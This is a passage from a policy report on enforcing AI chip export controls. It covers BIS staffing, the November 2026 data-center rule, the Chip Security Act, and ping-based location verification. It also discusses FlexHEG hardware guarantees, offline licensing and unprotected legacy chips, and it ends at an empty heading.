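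Huang maintained that Nvidia follows the export rules but cannot control how its chips move through the supply chain. In an opening statement quoted by Mollman (2026) in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, he also said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of misleading investors and the public, which he denied. He told the senators that Nvidia had already created compliance posts and a system called Fleet Intelligence, which helps it locate its chips.

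The testimony about Megaspeed is more useful for judging what a seller can monitor. Huang learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating the company. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, at least five months later, after inspections in which Megaspeed seemed reluctant to let Nvidia look at some of the boxes. Huang told senators that Nvidia was learning about Megaspeed's possible affiliates from the press. Even by Huang's account, the company with the best sales records in the industry did not know where many of its chips were. A customer can also keep a supplier's staff out of part of a building, and the supplier's only remedy is to stop selling, which does not recover the chips already delivered.

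### Who does the checking

BIS has a small staff for this work. Kessler (2026), the bureau's head, told a House committee in July that its enforcement unit had 299 positions, 25 officials stationed abroad and a budget of $122 million. The alleged Supermicro diversion was worth 20 times that budget. The administration has asked Congress for 669 positions, 65 officials abroad and $301 million for the next fiscal year. The number of overseas posts has grown quickly, from 12 in June 2025, according to Axios (2025). BIS as a whole had grown slowly before that, from 403 funded positions in fiscal 2013 to 585 in 2024, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

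These people enforce controls on every kind of sensitive export, so AI chips get only part of their time. Judging by the customs records that Epoch AI used, about 18 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 went to countries other than the United States and China. Out of a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, that is about 3.6 million, or 144,000 for each of the 25 officials abroad.

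The task looks more manageable if officials inspect buildings rather than individual chips. Among other duties, overseas officials make end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that a buyer still has the goods and is using them as promised. If each of the 25 officials did only these checks and made one a week, they could make about 1,300 a year. The chips that the five largest owners don't hold could fill at most 5,900 clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, the 25 officials could visit about a fifth of these clusters each year, and 65 officials could visit more than half.

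More information might not help much without more investigators. Kessler told the committee that enforcement officials already have more cases and leads than they can handle. A system tracking every chip might produce 20,000 false alarms a month, which would be about 67 for each of the 299 positions. Location verification could still help investigators decide which leads to follow first if its error rate is low.

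### The November 2026 rule on data centers

Until recently, a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it was forbidden to buy. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. An interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, restricts some of these rentals.

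Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if it has "knowledge" that the data center will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. At 40 percent of their peak speed, those chips could reach the draft US–China treaty's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 38 days.

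If a data center starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold after the chips are delivered, its owner or operator needs a licence then, even if it had nothing to do with the original export. Sites that were already doing so have until about February 17, 2027, to get one or face restrictions on future purchases. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold applies to the combined total of data centers networked to work as one. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use.

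A second part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer has a US headquarters or parent. Suppliers to those buyers have to file reports instead. Singapore and Malaysia are obvious choices given the Megaspeed case and the gap in the customs data. Vietnam and India, which were also on the routes C4ADS mapped, are not on the list, though the Commerce Secretary can add countries.

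This moves some of the legal responsibility from the buyer to the facility. For the first time, what happens inside a foreign data center can determine whether the chips there are legal, and the operator has to know who its customers are. But the rule doesn't amount to consolidation, because it places no inspectors or monitoring equipment in the buildings. The controls also still depend on where a customer's parent company has its headquarters, which a front company can hide. BIS would still have to rely mostly on tips, records, intelligence and occasional visits to learn of violations.

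Customers could also split their work among unconnected data centers. Tang and Tran describe a working group whose participants noted that if a sensitive job can run on ten separate clusters, regulators may need a threshold ten times lower, which would bring many more ordinary users under scrutiny. Chips inside the United States raise a separate legal question because their owners never export them. The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export-control authority to cloud computing.

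Tang and Tran also warned, months before the rule appeared, that tighter limits on renting could push Chinese firms back toward buying hardware, including smuggled hardware. Those firms can now apply for H200s legally, which may meet some of the demand. They cannot do the same for Blackwell chips, which already made up about half of the chips Epoch AI believes smugglers brought into China in 2025.

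## The Chip Security Act and checking a chip's location by signal delay

US officials often learn that a buyer has diverted AI chips only after the chips have reached China. The Chip Security Act would add to the current system of licences and investigations by requiring exporters to keep checking where their chips are after delivery. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a revised version in March 2026.

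The bill has a good chance of becoming law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add it and two other chip bills to that package, which Beijing denounced as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On December 3, the day Jensen Huang testified, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to the plan. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that criticism of Huang and Nvidia pushed lawmakers to back the package.

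A senior House Republican released the text of the defense bill on December 8. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the House could vote on it the same week. Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) reports that the text includes language from the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

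### What the bill requires

The bill as introduced covers advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them, which US export rules classify as 3A090 and 4A090. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the main provisions of the version that the House committee passed. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department must require every covered product to have a "chip security mechanism" when it is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether the product has gone illegally to a forbidden destination, using techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law.

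The definition of the mechanism covers software, firmware and hardware, but also physical measures such as periodic audits at the buyer's site, so despite its name the mechanism doesn't have to be in the chip. Exporters could comply through inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Rehman notes that any one method is enough and that Commerce decides which. The same law could therefore lead to a daily automated check of every exported chip or only to signed letters, which a front company would readily provide.

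Commerce must also write a rule that makes companies report to BIS any evidence of tampering and any case where a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination. The second requirement may be the most useful part of the bill, because a company would have to report a chip it can't account for even if it has no evidence of smuggling. The rule has to allow a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism first.

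The committee's version gives Commerce much more time than the original bill did:

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Basic mechanism on exported chips | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Rule on reporting failures and tampering | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year after enactment | 2 years after enactment |
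| Requirement for stronger mechanisms | Commerce "shall" impose it | Commerce "may" impose it, within 2 years of the assessment |

If the March deadlines survive and the president signs the bill in December 2026, the basic requirement could start as late as December 2027 and any stronger one as late as December 2030. Rehman, who has no legal training, assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. The post also criticizes the word "periodic" because owners who know when auditors are coming can move incriminating equipment off-site beforehand. Commerce could fix this by requiring random or short-notice audits in its rules.

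The requirement wouldn't cover chips that are already abroad and stay with their current owners, so it would miss the same chips as a register that listed only new ones. Chips in American data centers would also be exempt until somebody exports them, and a smuggler who ships them from the United States won't add a location mechanism first. The committee's text lets Commerce record the location and user of every exported advanced chip, but doesn't require it to. Without that record, officials would have trouble telling which chips should be responding to location checks.

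The bill doesn't require features that limit what a chip does. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, from a group that campaigns for the bill, quotes a clause saying that the act may not be read as requiring features that hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A kill switch would let somebody disable the chip remotely, and geofencing would stop it from working outside an approved area. The group describes the clause as forbidding these features, but the quoted wording only means that the act doesn't require them, so a chip company could still choose to add one.

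### How a ping limits a chip's distance

The strictest option in the bill relies on a *ping*, a short message that a computer sends to another machine to see how long the reply takes. Ping-based location verification uses the reply time to calculate how far away the chip could be. It needs a server in a known place, which engineers call a landmark, and a private key inside the chip. The check goes as follows:

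1. The server picks a random number, records the time and sends the number to the chip as a challenge.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends the signature back.
3. The server records when the reply arrives and checks the signature against the public key on file for that chip.
4. The server calculates the greatest distance the signal could have covered in the time between challenge and reply.

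The signal has to travel both ways, so the distance *d* between the server and the chip satisfies

*d* ≤ *v t* / 2,

where *t* is the round-trip time and *v* is the speed of the signal. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 km per second, or two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way. The chip is at most about 1,000 km away if the signal went through fiber, or 1,500 km away at the speed of light in a vacuum, which nothing can exceed. Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore adds 100 km to the limit in fiber and 150 km in a vacuum.

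An owner who delays the reply only increases *t*, which makes the chip look farther away. To make a distant chip look near, the owner would need the reply to arrive sooner, but the chip can't prepare its signature in advance because the challenge is random. Using a second computer near the server to relay messages to a chip in China doesn't help either, because the challenge still has to travel to China and the signature has to travel back.

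The method works well where the approved location is far from China. The table gives three examples, which use straight-line distances and ignore small islands that China controls in the South China Sea.

| Server's city | Distance to nearest part of China | Reply time that rules out China, in fiber | Reply time that rules out China, by any route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | about 1,970 km (Hainan) | under 19.7 ms | under 13.1 ms |
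| Tokyo | about 1,080 km (Jilin) | under 10.8 ms | under 7.2 ms |
| Hanoi | about 140 km (Guangxi) | under 1.4 ms | under 0.9 ms |

A chip in a Singapore data center should easily reply to a server in the same city within 13 milliseconds. Verifying a chip's location in Hanoi is much harder. The reply time includes the time the chip takes to produce a signature, so a chip that needed one millisecond to sign would fail the strictest test even next to the server. The verifier could subtract the chip model's minimum signing time, but the remaining margin would be very small. Chips near Ho Chi Minh City, almost 900 km from China, would be easier to verify.

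The conclusion from the 10-millisecond reply in the earlier example depends on the assumed signal speed. If the reply went to a server in Tokyo, a verifier could rule out China for a signal that traveled through fiber, but not for one that traveled by radio or by laser between satellites. A careful verifier would assume the speed of light in a vacuum and repeat the request until a reply arrived in under 7.2 milliseconds.

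Using a typical internet speed instead is riskier. Ordinary traffic takes indirect routes and waits at routers, so it covers less distance per millisecond than light in a straight fiber. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that an adversary could get unexpectedly fast replies by using dark fiber, meaning private cable without the usual congestion. For example, if the verifier assumes that traffic covers 50 km per millisecond of round-trip time, it would read 10 milliseconds as 500 km, but a chip on a direct private cable could be 1,000 km away.

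IAPS distinguishes between showing that a chip is outside a restricted country and finding a chip that could be anywhere. The Chip Security Act mostly needs the first, which is easier. It takes one sufficiently fast reply from the chip to a server in the right place, and IAPS thinks this check is probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible. Finding a chip that could be anywhere takes measurements from several servers and still has unsolved problems. For example, an owner could distort the estimated position by delaying replies to some servers more than others.

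Other location methods are far more precise, but IAPS considers them too easy to fake:

| Method | Typical precision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip reports its position from GPS | 3 to 100 m | Cheap to fake, and satellite signals may not reach a data center |
| Chip reports nearby cell towers or Wi-Fi routers | 50 to 500 m in most urban areas | Depends on insecure infrastructure and usually needs an antenna |
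| Servers measure signal delay | 10 to 1,000 km | Needs a network of secure servers near the chips |

Equipment for faking a GPS signal can cost as little as $200, according to IAPS. Signal delay gives a less precise location than GPS but is harder to fake, which makes it much more useful for export control.

### When a chip doesn't reply

The delay check doesn't show where a smuggled chip has gone. If the chip's owner blocks the pings, or the reply from China arrives too late, the verifier learns only that it can no longer confirm the chip is where it should be. IAPS lists chips that stop reporting among the suspicious cases regulators could investigate.

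Many legally held chips would also fail to reply because they are in a warehouse, on a ship, switched off, broken or behind a firewall that blocks the server. Chips waiting for installation alone number in the millions. If every missing reply triggered an investigation, officials would spend most of their time inspecting chips that are still in their crates.

A sensible rule would set a date by which the chips in each order should be online, and would treat a large group of unresponsive chips as more serious than a single one. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Bloomberg reported that smugglers moved more than 8,000 AI chips to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company over six months. Once the chips were in Russia, a server in India would have received no timely reply from them, and thousands of AI chips missing from a pharmaceutical company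 would have given investigators an easy lead.

IAPS suggests that a sudden rise or fall in a chip's usual reply time may mean somebody has moved the chip. A new cable route can have the same effect, so some alarms will be false. An official would have to contact the owner, and sometimes visit, to find out the cause.

### The CSET comparison of pings and inspections

Jacob Feldgoise and two CSET colleagues, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compared ways of checking a chip's location in *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), and Feldgoise explained the results in an interview with Tavenner. They reviewed five methods:

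- physical inspections, in which somebody visits the site
- mail-in inspections
- video inspections
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, which includes GPS, methods based on the networks a chip connects to, and pings.

CSET judged each method by whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings currently meet all four criteria. Every other method fails on security, and some also fail on verifiability or accuracy. CSET recommends that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets all four, which would rule out relying on the owner's word or a video call.

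The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modeling what physical inspections and pings would each cost and how many diverted chips each should detect. Inspections didn't detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. Feldgoise still said that pings have serious limitations, and recommended inspections as a supplement, especially for enforcement after a ping has raised suspicion.

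Running the model through ten million scenarios shows that its ranking doesn't depend on one particular guess about costs or detection rates, but it can't show how real smugglers would respond. Feldgoise says no one can know how much smuggling location checks would deter. He expects them to help by giving investigators leads and by making smugglers spend money on evasion.

A rough calculation shows why pings find more missing chips per dollar than inspections. IAPS estimates that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Suppose it covers 3 million exported chips, at about 33 cents each, while an inspector's visit costs $5,000 and covers a site with 1,000 chips, at $5 each. Even if the inspector found 90 percent of the missing chips, pings would find as many per dollar by detecting only 6 percent. All of these figures except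 the $1 million are invented, but pings would keep a large advantage under many other assumptions.

Investigating alarms could cost much more than sending the pings. If 3 million chips produced one false alarm per thousand chips each month, and each alarm were investigated separately for $5,000, the investigations would cost $180 million a year, which is more than BIS's whole enforcement budget.

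Visits also cost less per chip at larger sites. A $5,000 visit costs $50 per chip at a site with 100 chips but five cents at a site with 100,000. Pings should therefore have the largest advantage over visits for chips scattered among small buyers, and the smallest in the large data centers that a consolidation agreement would cover. An inspector in one of those data centers can also check much more than the chips' location.

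An annual inspection would reveal a theft about six months late on average, while daily pings would reveal a missing reply within a day. Feldgoise describes the goal of enforcement as disrupting large smuggling rings to reduce future diversion, since preventing all smuggling is impossible. A warning after one day could stop the next shipment to the same buyer, even if the missing chips are already in China.

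### Whether chip makers can do it

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other American chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsored the bill, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had a different view in private. According to Newsroom America, he recalled their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this."

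Foster's account is weak evidence on its own because he supports the bill, he said that Nvidia never put anything in writing, and the company didn't respond to requests for comment. But independent technical work also supports it. IAPS found that software-only checks are feasible in the near future, probably without new hardware. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists methods that policymakers could put in place in about a year, the same period the committee's version gives Commerce.

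The trade press is fairly optimistic too. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* states that methods for showing where a chip has been shipped are mature. It contrasts them with the old practice, in which employees watched a production run, followed the chips to their destination and accounted for every sealed crate. That practice was expensive and open to abuse, and it would be hard to repeat for millions of chips.

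The fairest part of the industry's complaint is that location checks are "untested." Timing a signed reply is technically simple, but doing it for millions of chips, with hostile owners and unreliable networks, is much harder. IAPS suggests that chip designers start with chips that face an especially high risk of diversion. A trial like that would give Commerce measured false-alarm rates before it had to write a rule for everyone.

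In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor the performance of their chips across data center locations. The data could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but wouldn't say whether the technology could prevent smuggling.

A year later, the company was much more open about it. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told senators that Nvidia had developed and deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling". He added that no company could stop smuggling alone and offered to share information with the government. His statement is hard to reconcile with the view that checking a chip's location is infeasible. But customers use Fleet Intelligence to manage their own chips, which is very different from a compulsory check. Smugglers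 have no reason to run it, so unless Nvidia required everyone to report, it would mostly learn about customers with nothing to hide.

### Foreign buyers, offline sites and old firmware

Nvidia has said it wants "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." in its chips, a line the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes and agrees with. One concern is security, because any feature that communicates with an outside server gives hackers another place to look for flaws. Another is trust, and CSIS asks whether measures like those in the bill will preserve global confidence in American technology. A buyer in Malaysia or Brazil might reasonably wonder what else a chip is sending to the United States.

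The reply to a ping can consist of just the chip's identity and a signature, and the server estimates the chip's distance, often with an uncertainty of hundreds of kilometers. IAPS describes the method as a way for owners to make verifiable claims about their chips' approximate location, and says it wouldn't allow invasive, unilateral monitoring. The check reveals almost nothing new about a buyer who has already given the seller a delivery address.

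Supporters also argue that location checks could help exports. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund thinks that without them BIS has to choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers toward Chinese chips, and approvals that allow large-scale diversion. IAPS expects that better tracking would reduce the need for bans or licences covering entire countries. This is a good argument only if Washington relaxes some restrictions in return, because otherwise buyers would face location checks on top of the existing licences.

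Buyers are harder to reassure about future requirements than about the current check. A buyer who accepts a harmless location check today knows that Commerce may require stronger mechanisms in a few years and that the manufacturer can change the firmware. Publishing the code that answers the pings and letting customers' engineers inspect it would help buyers trust the current version, but it would do little to reassure a government that expects American policy to change.

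Some data centers have no internet connection, usually for security reasons, so chips there can't respond to an outside server. The committee's version allows for these sites by counting periodic on-site audits as a mechanism. Such audits would be affordable if only a few sites needed them, but smugglers could exploit the exemption. A front company could claim its data center is offline and then show an inspector borrowed servers. Inspectors would need to check serial numbers and arrive with little warning.

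Owners can also decline a firmware update. For new exports, the seller can install the software before shipping and make continued replies a condition of sale. IAPS's software-only design could in principle run on many chips that customers already own, but the owners would have to agree to install it. Nvidia could press them to do so by offering updates and future deliveries only to customers who take part. This would influence a cloud company that wants next year's chips, but not a shell company that plans to disappear.

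### Fingerprints instead of stored keys

An owner with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its stored key and then answer the pings from somewhere else. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying chips by hardware fingerprints instead, so that the owner has no secret key to copy. A fingerprint is a pattern in a chip's behavior that distinguishes it from others of the same model.

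Their proof of concept re-identified graphics processors with 100 percent accuracy in its best result, but only in small-scale tests. A perfect score in a small test is weak evidence of performance on millions of chips. By a standard statistical rule, no errors in 100 independent trials is still consistent with a true error rate of about 3 percent. Across 3 million chips, that could mean 90,000 mistakes in each round of checks. Bringing the plausible error rate down to one in a million would take about 3 million trials without an error.

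Fingerprints would also have to stay recognizable as chips age and change temperature. They would need to be part of the timed exchange, because otherwise an owner could measure the real chip's fingerprint in China and have a computer in Singapore send the result. For now the proposal is a promising answer to one weakness of pings, but a monitor would still need inspectors to check a sample of chips by hand.

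### What a verified location leaves unknown

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in a Singapore server could be doing ordinary cloud work for an American business, or a middleman linked to China could be using it, along with many others, to train a model. A signal-delay check couldn't tell these cases apart, because both chips would answer the same server in the same few milliseconds. The article's other objection, that real-time tracking is infeasible at scale, is less convincing, since a ping can reach a chip whatever server it sits in and export enforcement doesn't need constant updates.

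If chips become harder to move, smugglers can rent out computing power instead. The November 2026 rule on foreign data centers restricts some of this business, but pings can't show whether a data center's Chinese customers have crossed the rule's threshold or who owns the company that signed the lease. To find out, BIS would need the operator's customer records and a way to check whether the names in them are real.

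Regulators can learn only a little more from location data about what the chips are doing. IAPS suggests that they could use it to spot large clusters, which might indicate that somebody is training an AI model, and to roughly estimate the model's size. But the locations are precise to 10 km at best, so 10,000 chips that appear to be in the same place might be one cluster or might belong to fifty different companies in the same city. Even a confirmed cluster could be either training a new model or answering users' questions with an old one, and its replies to the server would look the same in both cases.

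## Chips that enforce rules themselves

The most ambitious kind of chip tracking would monitor how chips are used as well as their location. Hardware built into each chip could provide proof of how its owner had used it or block forbidden work. If this worked, governments could leave chips where they are and worry much less about how many there are.

The best-developed proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), a concept from the researcher David Dalrymple. ARIA, a British government research funder, commissioned a three-part study of it, published in April 2025.

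### The parts of a FlexHEG chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding two components to an ordinary AI chip. The first, the *guarantee processor*, is a small general-purpose processor between the AI chip and the outside world. It can read the data and instructions going in and out, encrypt what leaves so that only approved recipients can read it, and sign statements about what the chip has done.

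The *secure enclosure* is a sealed housing around the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. If its sensors detect a break-in, it erases the secret keys inside, and it can also ruin the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses. The designers keep this response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

An owner could use these parts just to make claims that others can check. For example, the owner could combine signed receipts from thousands of chips into one statement that a model took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, without revealing how the developer trained it. Alternatively, the guarantee processor could hold a set of rules and block any work that breaks them.

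The rules need to change as AI does, so the guarantee processor accepts updates, but only with enough signatures. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the code for a version in which a minimum number of approved parties must sign. If seven governments held keys and an update needed five signatures, no single government could change the rules or block a change. An owner might refuse an update that tightened the rules, so the processor could stop the chip if no update arrived for, say, three months.

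The enclosure must let heat out without letting tools in, and Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting everything an H100 exchanges with its neighbors over its fastest links would take the equivalent of about 3 percent of its computing power. Encrypting its memory traffic would take about 11 percent, which is a good reason to put the memory inside the enclosure.

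### A cap on how many chips work together

Suppose an agreement allows at most 1,000 chips to work on one task. A single chip does much the same matrix multiplications in a cluster of 1,000 as in one of 100,000, so the guarantee processors have to control the links between chips. Petrie and Aarne describe how chips could form an encrypted cluster, and the same procedure could apply the cap:

1. The operator declares a map of the cluster, showing every chip and where it will send data.
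2. Each guarantee processor reads the map and refuses to continue if it shows more than 1,000 chips.
3. The processor gets the public keys of the chips it will send data to, from a stored table or from an outside authority that approves the cluster.
4. It creates a random session key and uses it to encrypt everything its chip sends.
5. It sends the session key only to the chips on its list, encrypted with their public keys.
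6. The processors at those chips recover the session key and use it to decrypt the data.

Somebody could plug a 1,001st chip into the same network, but it would never receive a key, so it could not read the traffic. If the processors use the stored table, no outside authority has to know the cluster exists.

An owner with 10,000 chips could get around the rule by setting up ten clusters of 1,000 and passing results among them, so the rule must also limit how much data leaves each cluster. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, no published analysis shows what bandwidth limit would prevent frontier training while still allowing legitimate scientific computing. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on chips spread across continents and connected at ordinary internet speeds.

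A capped cluster can also run for longer. At 40 percent of peak speed, 1,000 H100s would reach the draft US–China treaty's training limit in about a month.

Counting operations would deal with both problems. In Petrie and Aarne's design, each guarantee processor keeps a log of the FLOP performed by every chip that contributed to its data, and sends the log with its results. The log has to list chips separately because a single running tally could count the same work twice. If one chip does 2,000 FLOP, a second adds 1,000, and the result goes back to the first, the tally would give 5,000 instead of the true total of 3,000.

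A developer could still take a half-trained model out of the system and bring it back disguised as new data. To prevent this, auditors could vouch for outside data, or the processors could reject it until it was several months old. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run and a three-month delay, a developer who split a 10²⁷ FLOP run into ten pieces would need more than two years to finish.

### Licences that run out

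*Offline licensing* is much simpler, because the chip only checks whether it has a valid permit and doesn't analyze its own work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares these permits to temporary passwords that unlock a set amount of computation.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that a firmware update could deliver. A licence is a small file with the chip's identity number, a licence number, an allowance of clock cycles and a regulator's signature. When the chip starts up, it checks that the signature is valid, that the licence is for this chip, and that the licence hasn't been used before. It then counts down the allowance and halts at zero until it gets another licence. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second would use up in about a week.

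The licence can arrive by any route, even email, so the method works in data centers with no internet connection, where location pings fail. The regulator also doesn't need to send a shutdown command, which an owner could block, because the chip stops if no licence arrives.

Licensing would have helped in the Supermicro case, because BIS could have stopped renewing the licences for chips the alleged front company had already received. But a front company that still looked legitimate would have received licences, so the method depends on the same customer checks that smugglers already get past.

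Shorter licences let a regulator disable a diverted chip sooner, but they fill the chip's storage faster. Petrie thinks existing chips may have secure space to record only tens or hundreds of used licences. A chip with room for 100 would run out in under two years on weekly licences. Three-month licences would last 25 years, but a diverted chip could then keep working for up to three months after the regulator stopped licensing it.

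Petrie concedes that the firmware version is vulnerable to physical attack, though repeating the attack on thousands of chips could be difficult. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a successor that is harder to attack because it builds the licence check into thousands of separate blocks across the chip. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1 percent of an H100, according to the figures in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

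Anyone who stole the regulator's signing keys could license any chip, and destroying every copy of the keys would permanently disable all the chips that depend on them. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends keeping backups in different places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to act together to use a key.

Requiring a licence for all use of a chip amounts to a remote kill switch, which the Chip Security Act doesn't require and Nvidia says it doesn't want. Petrie and colleagues suggest a milder version in which an unlicensed chip would still work in small clusters. The owner could then always use the chip in some way, but if that permanent permission had a flaw, regulators might be unable to fix it later.

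### Development estimates and progress

Early estimates were optimistic. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Aarne, Fist and Withers, said adequate hardware security would take 18 months to four years to develop if leading chip firms took part. If the firms had started when it was published, they would have been due to finish between mid-2025 and January 2028.

The time needed depends on what the chip's owner is willing to do. CNAS distinguishes between owners who are minimally, covertly or openly adversarial, and later estimates roughly fit the same division.

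| What the owner might do | Protection needed | Estimated time to develop |
|---|---|---|
| Try cheap attacks that work on many chips | Licensing through firmware | Up to 1 year (Petrie) |
| Tamper in secret, fearing inspectors | Enclosure that shows signs of tampering | 1 to 3 years (Petrie and Aarne) |
| Tamper openly | Enclosure that disables the chip | Several years (Petrie and colleagues) |

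The last row is the least certain. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, and they find it hard to estimate what each break-in would cost.

Progress has been slow. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still classed FlexHEG, on-chip counting of operations and embedded off-switches as needing research, a category for plausible ideas without working prototypes. Petrie and Aarne mention one FlexHEG prototype, which measures a chip's power use in detail. This prototype tests one source of evidence, but not a processor that controls the data path or an enclosure that can withstand attack by a state.

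Some of the parts already exist in Nvidia's H100, which can limit startup to approved firmware and sign reports about its own configuration. In the February 2025 talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple broke the full concept into six smaller problems and acknowledged that some remained unsolved. Dalrymple cited a project that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2013 to 2017 as evidence that software can be free of exploitable bugs.

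The research would be cheap by the industry's standards. Petrie and Aarne propose a program costing $10 million to $100 million, and their estimates for its separate projects add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years. Even $100 million is less than BIS's enforcement budget for one year. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calls for public funding of an open research program along these lines.

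More money wouldn't remove the manufacturing delay, though. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip designers would need one to four years to add the parts to their leading chips. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop mattering for frontier development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work, so a start in April 2025 would have meant waiting until about 2029 at the earliest. The designers' goal was large-scale deployment by 2027, which only retrofitted hardware or firmware could plausibly meet.

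### Chips already sold

If a government required FlexHEG on every new AI chip, millions of older chips would still lack it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that those chips will run for years with few or no guarantees.

If the world's AI computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, chips made before such a requirement would provide about 6 percent of the total after three years. If it grows only 1.5-fold a year, they would provide 30 percent. Even a small share can be dangerous. One percent of the roughly 33 million H100-equivalents that existed in mid-2026 could repeat Grok 4's training run in about six weeks.

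Delaying the requirement would leave more chips without the mechanism. If the requirement took effect in mid-2029 and growth stayed at 2.5-fold until then, about 500 million H100-equivalents would lack the mechanism.

Retrofitting could reduce that number. Petrie and Aarne favor replacing or reprogramming the network card, which handles traffic between a server and the rest of its cluster. Amazon already puts its own network cards in Nvidia-based servers. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

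But somebody has to find the chips first. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose taking a census based on chip makers' records, then recalling some of the chips for retrofitting. They expect high coverage because ownership is highly concentrated. But they admit that a government could pressure companies to falsify their records, and that nobody could conclusively prove that a government has no secret data center.

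So retrofitting would work best in large, known data centers, where inspectors could also count the chips and watch them directly. It would work worst on smuggled chips, because their owners have good reason to avoid a census. Firmware updates have the same limit, even if chip makers required them for warranties and future purchases, as Petrie suggests.

Aarne and Petrie would register the remaining unprotected chips, inspect a random sample, and limit how many an owner could put in one cluster. They would probably exempt gaming cards. Like Scher and Thiergart, they expect intelligence agencies to notice a state or large company using the cards in bulk, and they doubt that training a very powerful model across many home computers will ever be feasible. Recalling the cards already in people's homes would be impractical in any case.

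Gaming cards can still run or modify smaller models. Aarne and Petrie answer that FlexHEG chips would keep the most powerful models locked inside the protected system, so people with gaming cards couldn't get them. That wouldn't cover models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download.

### Whether such chips would make consolidation unnecessary

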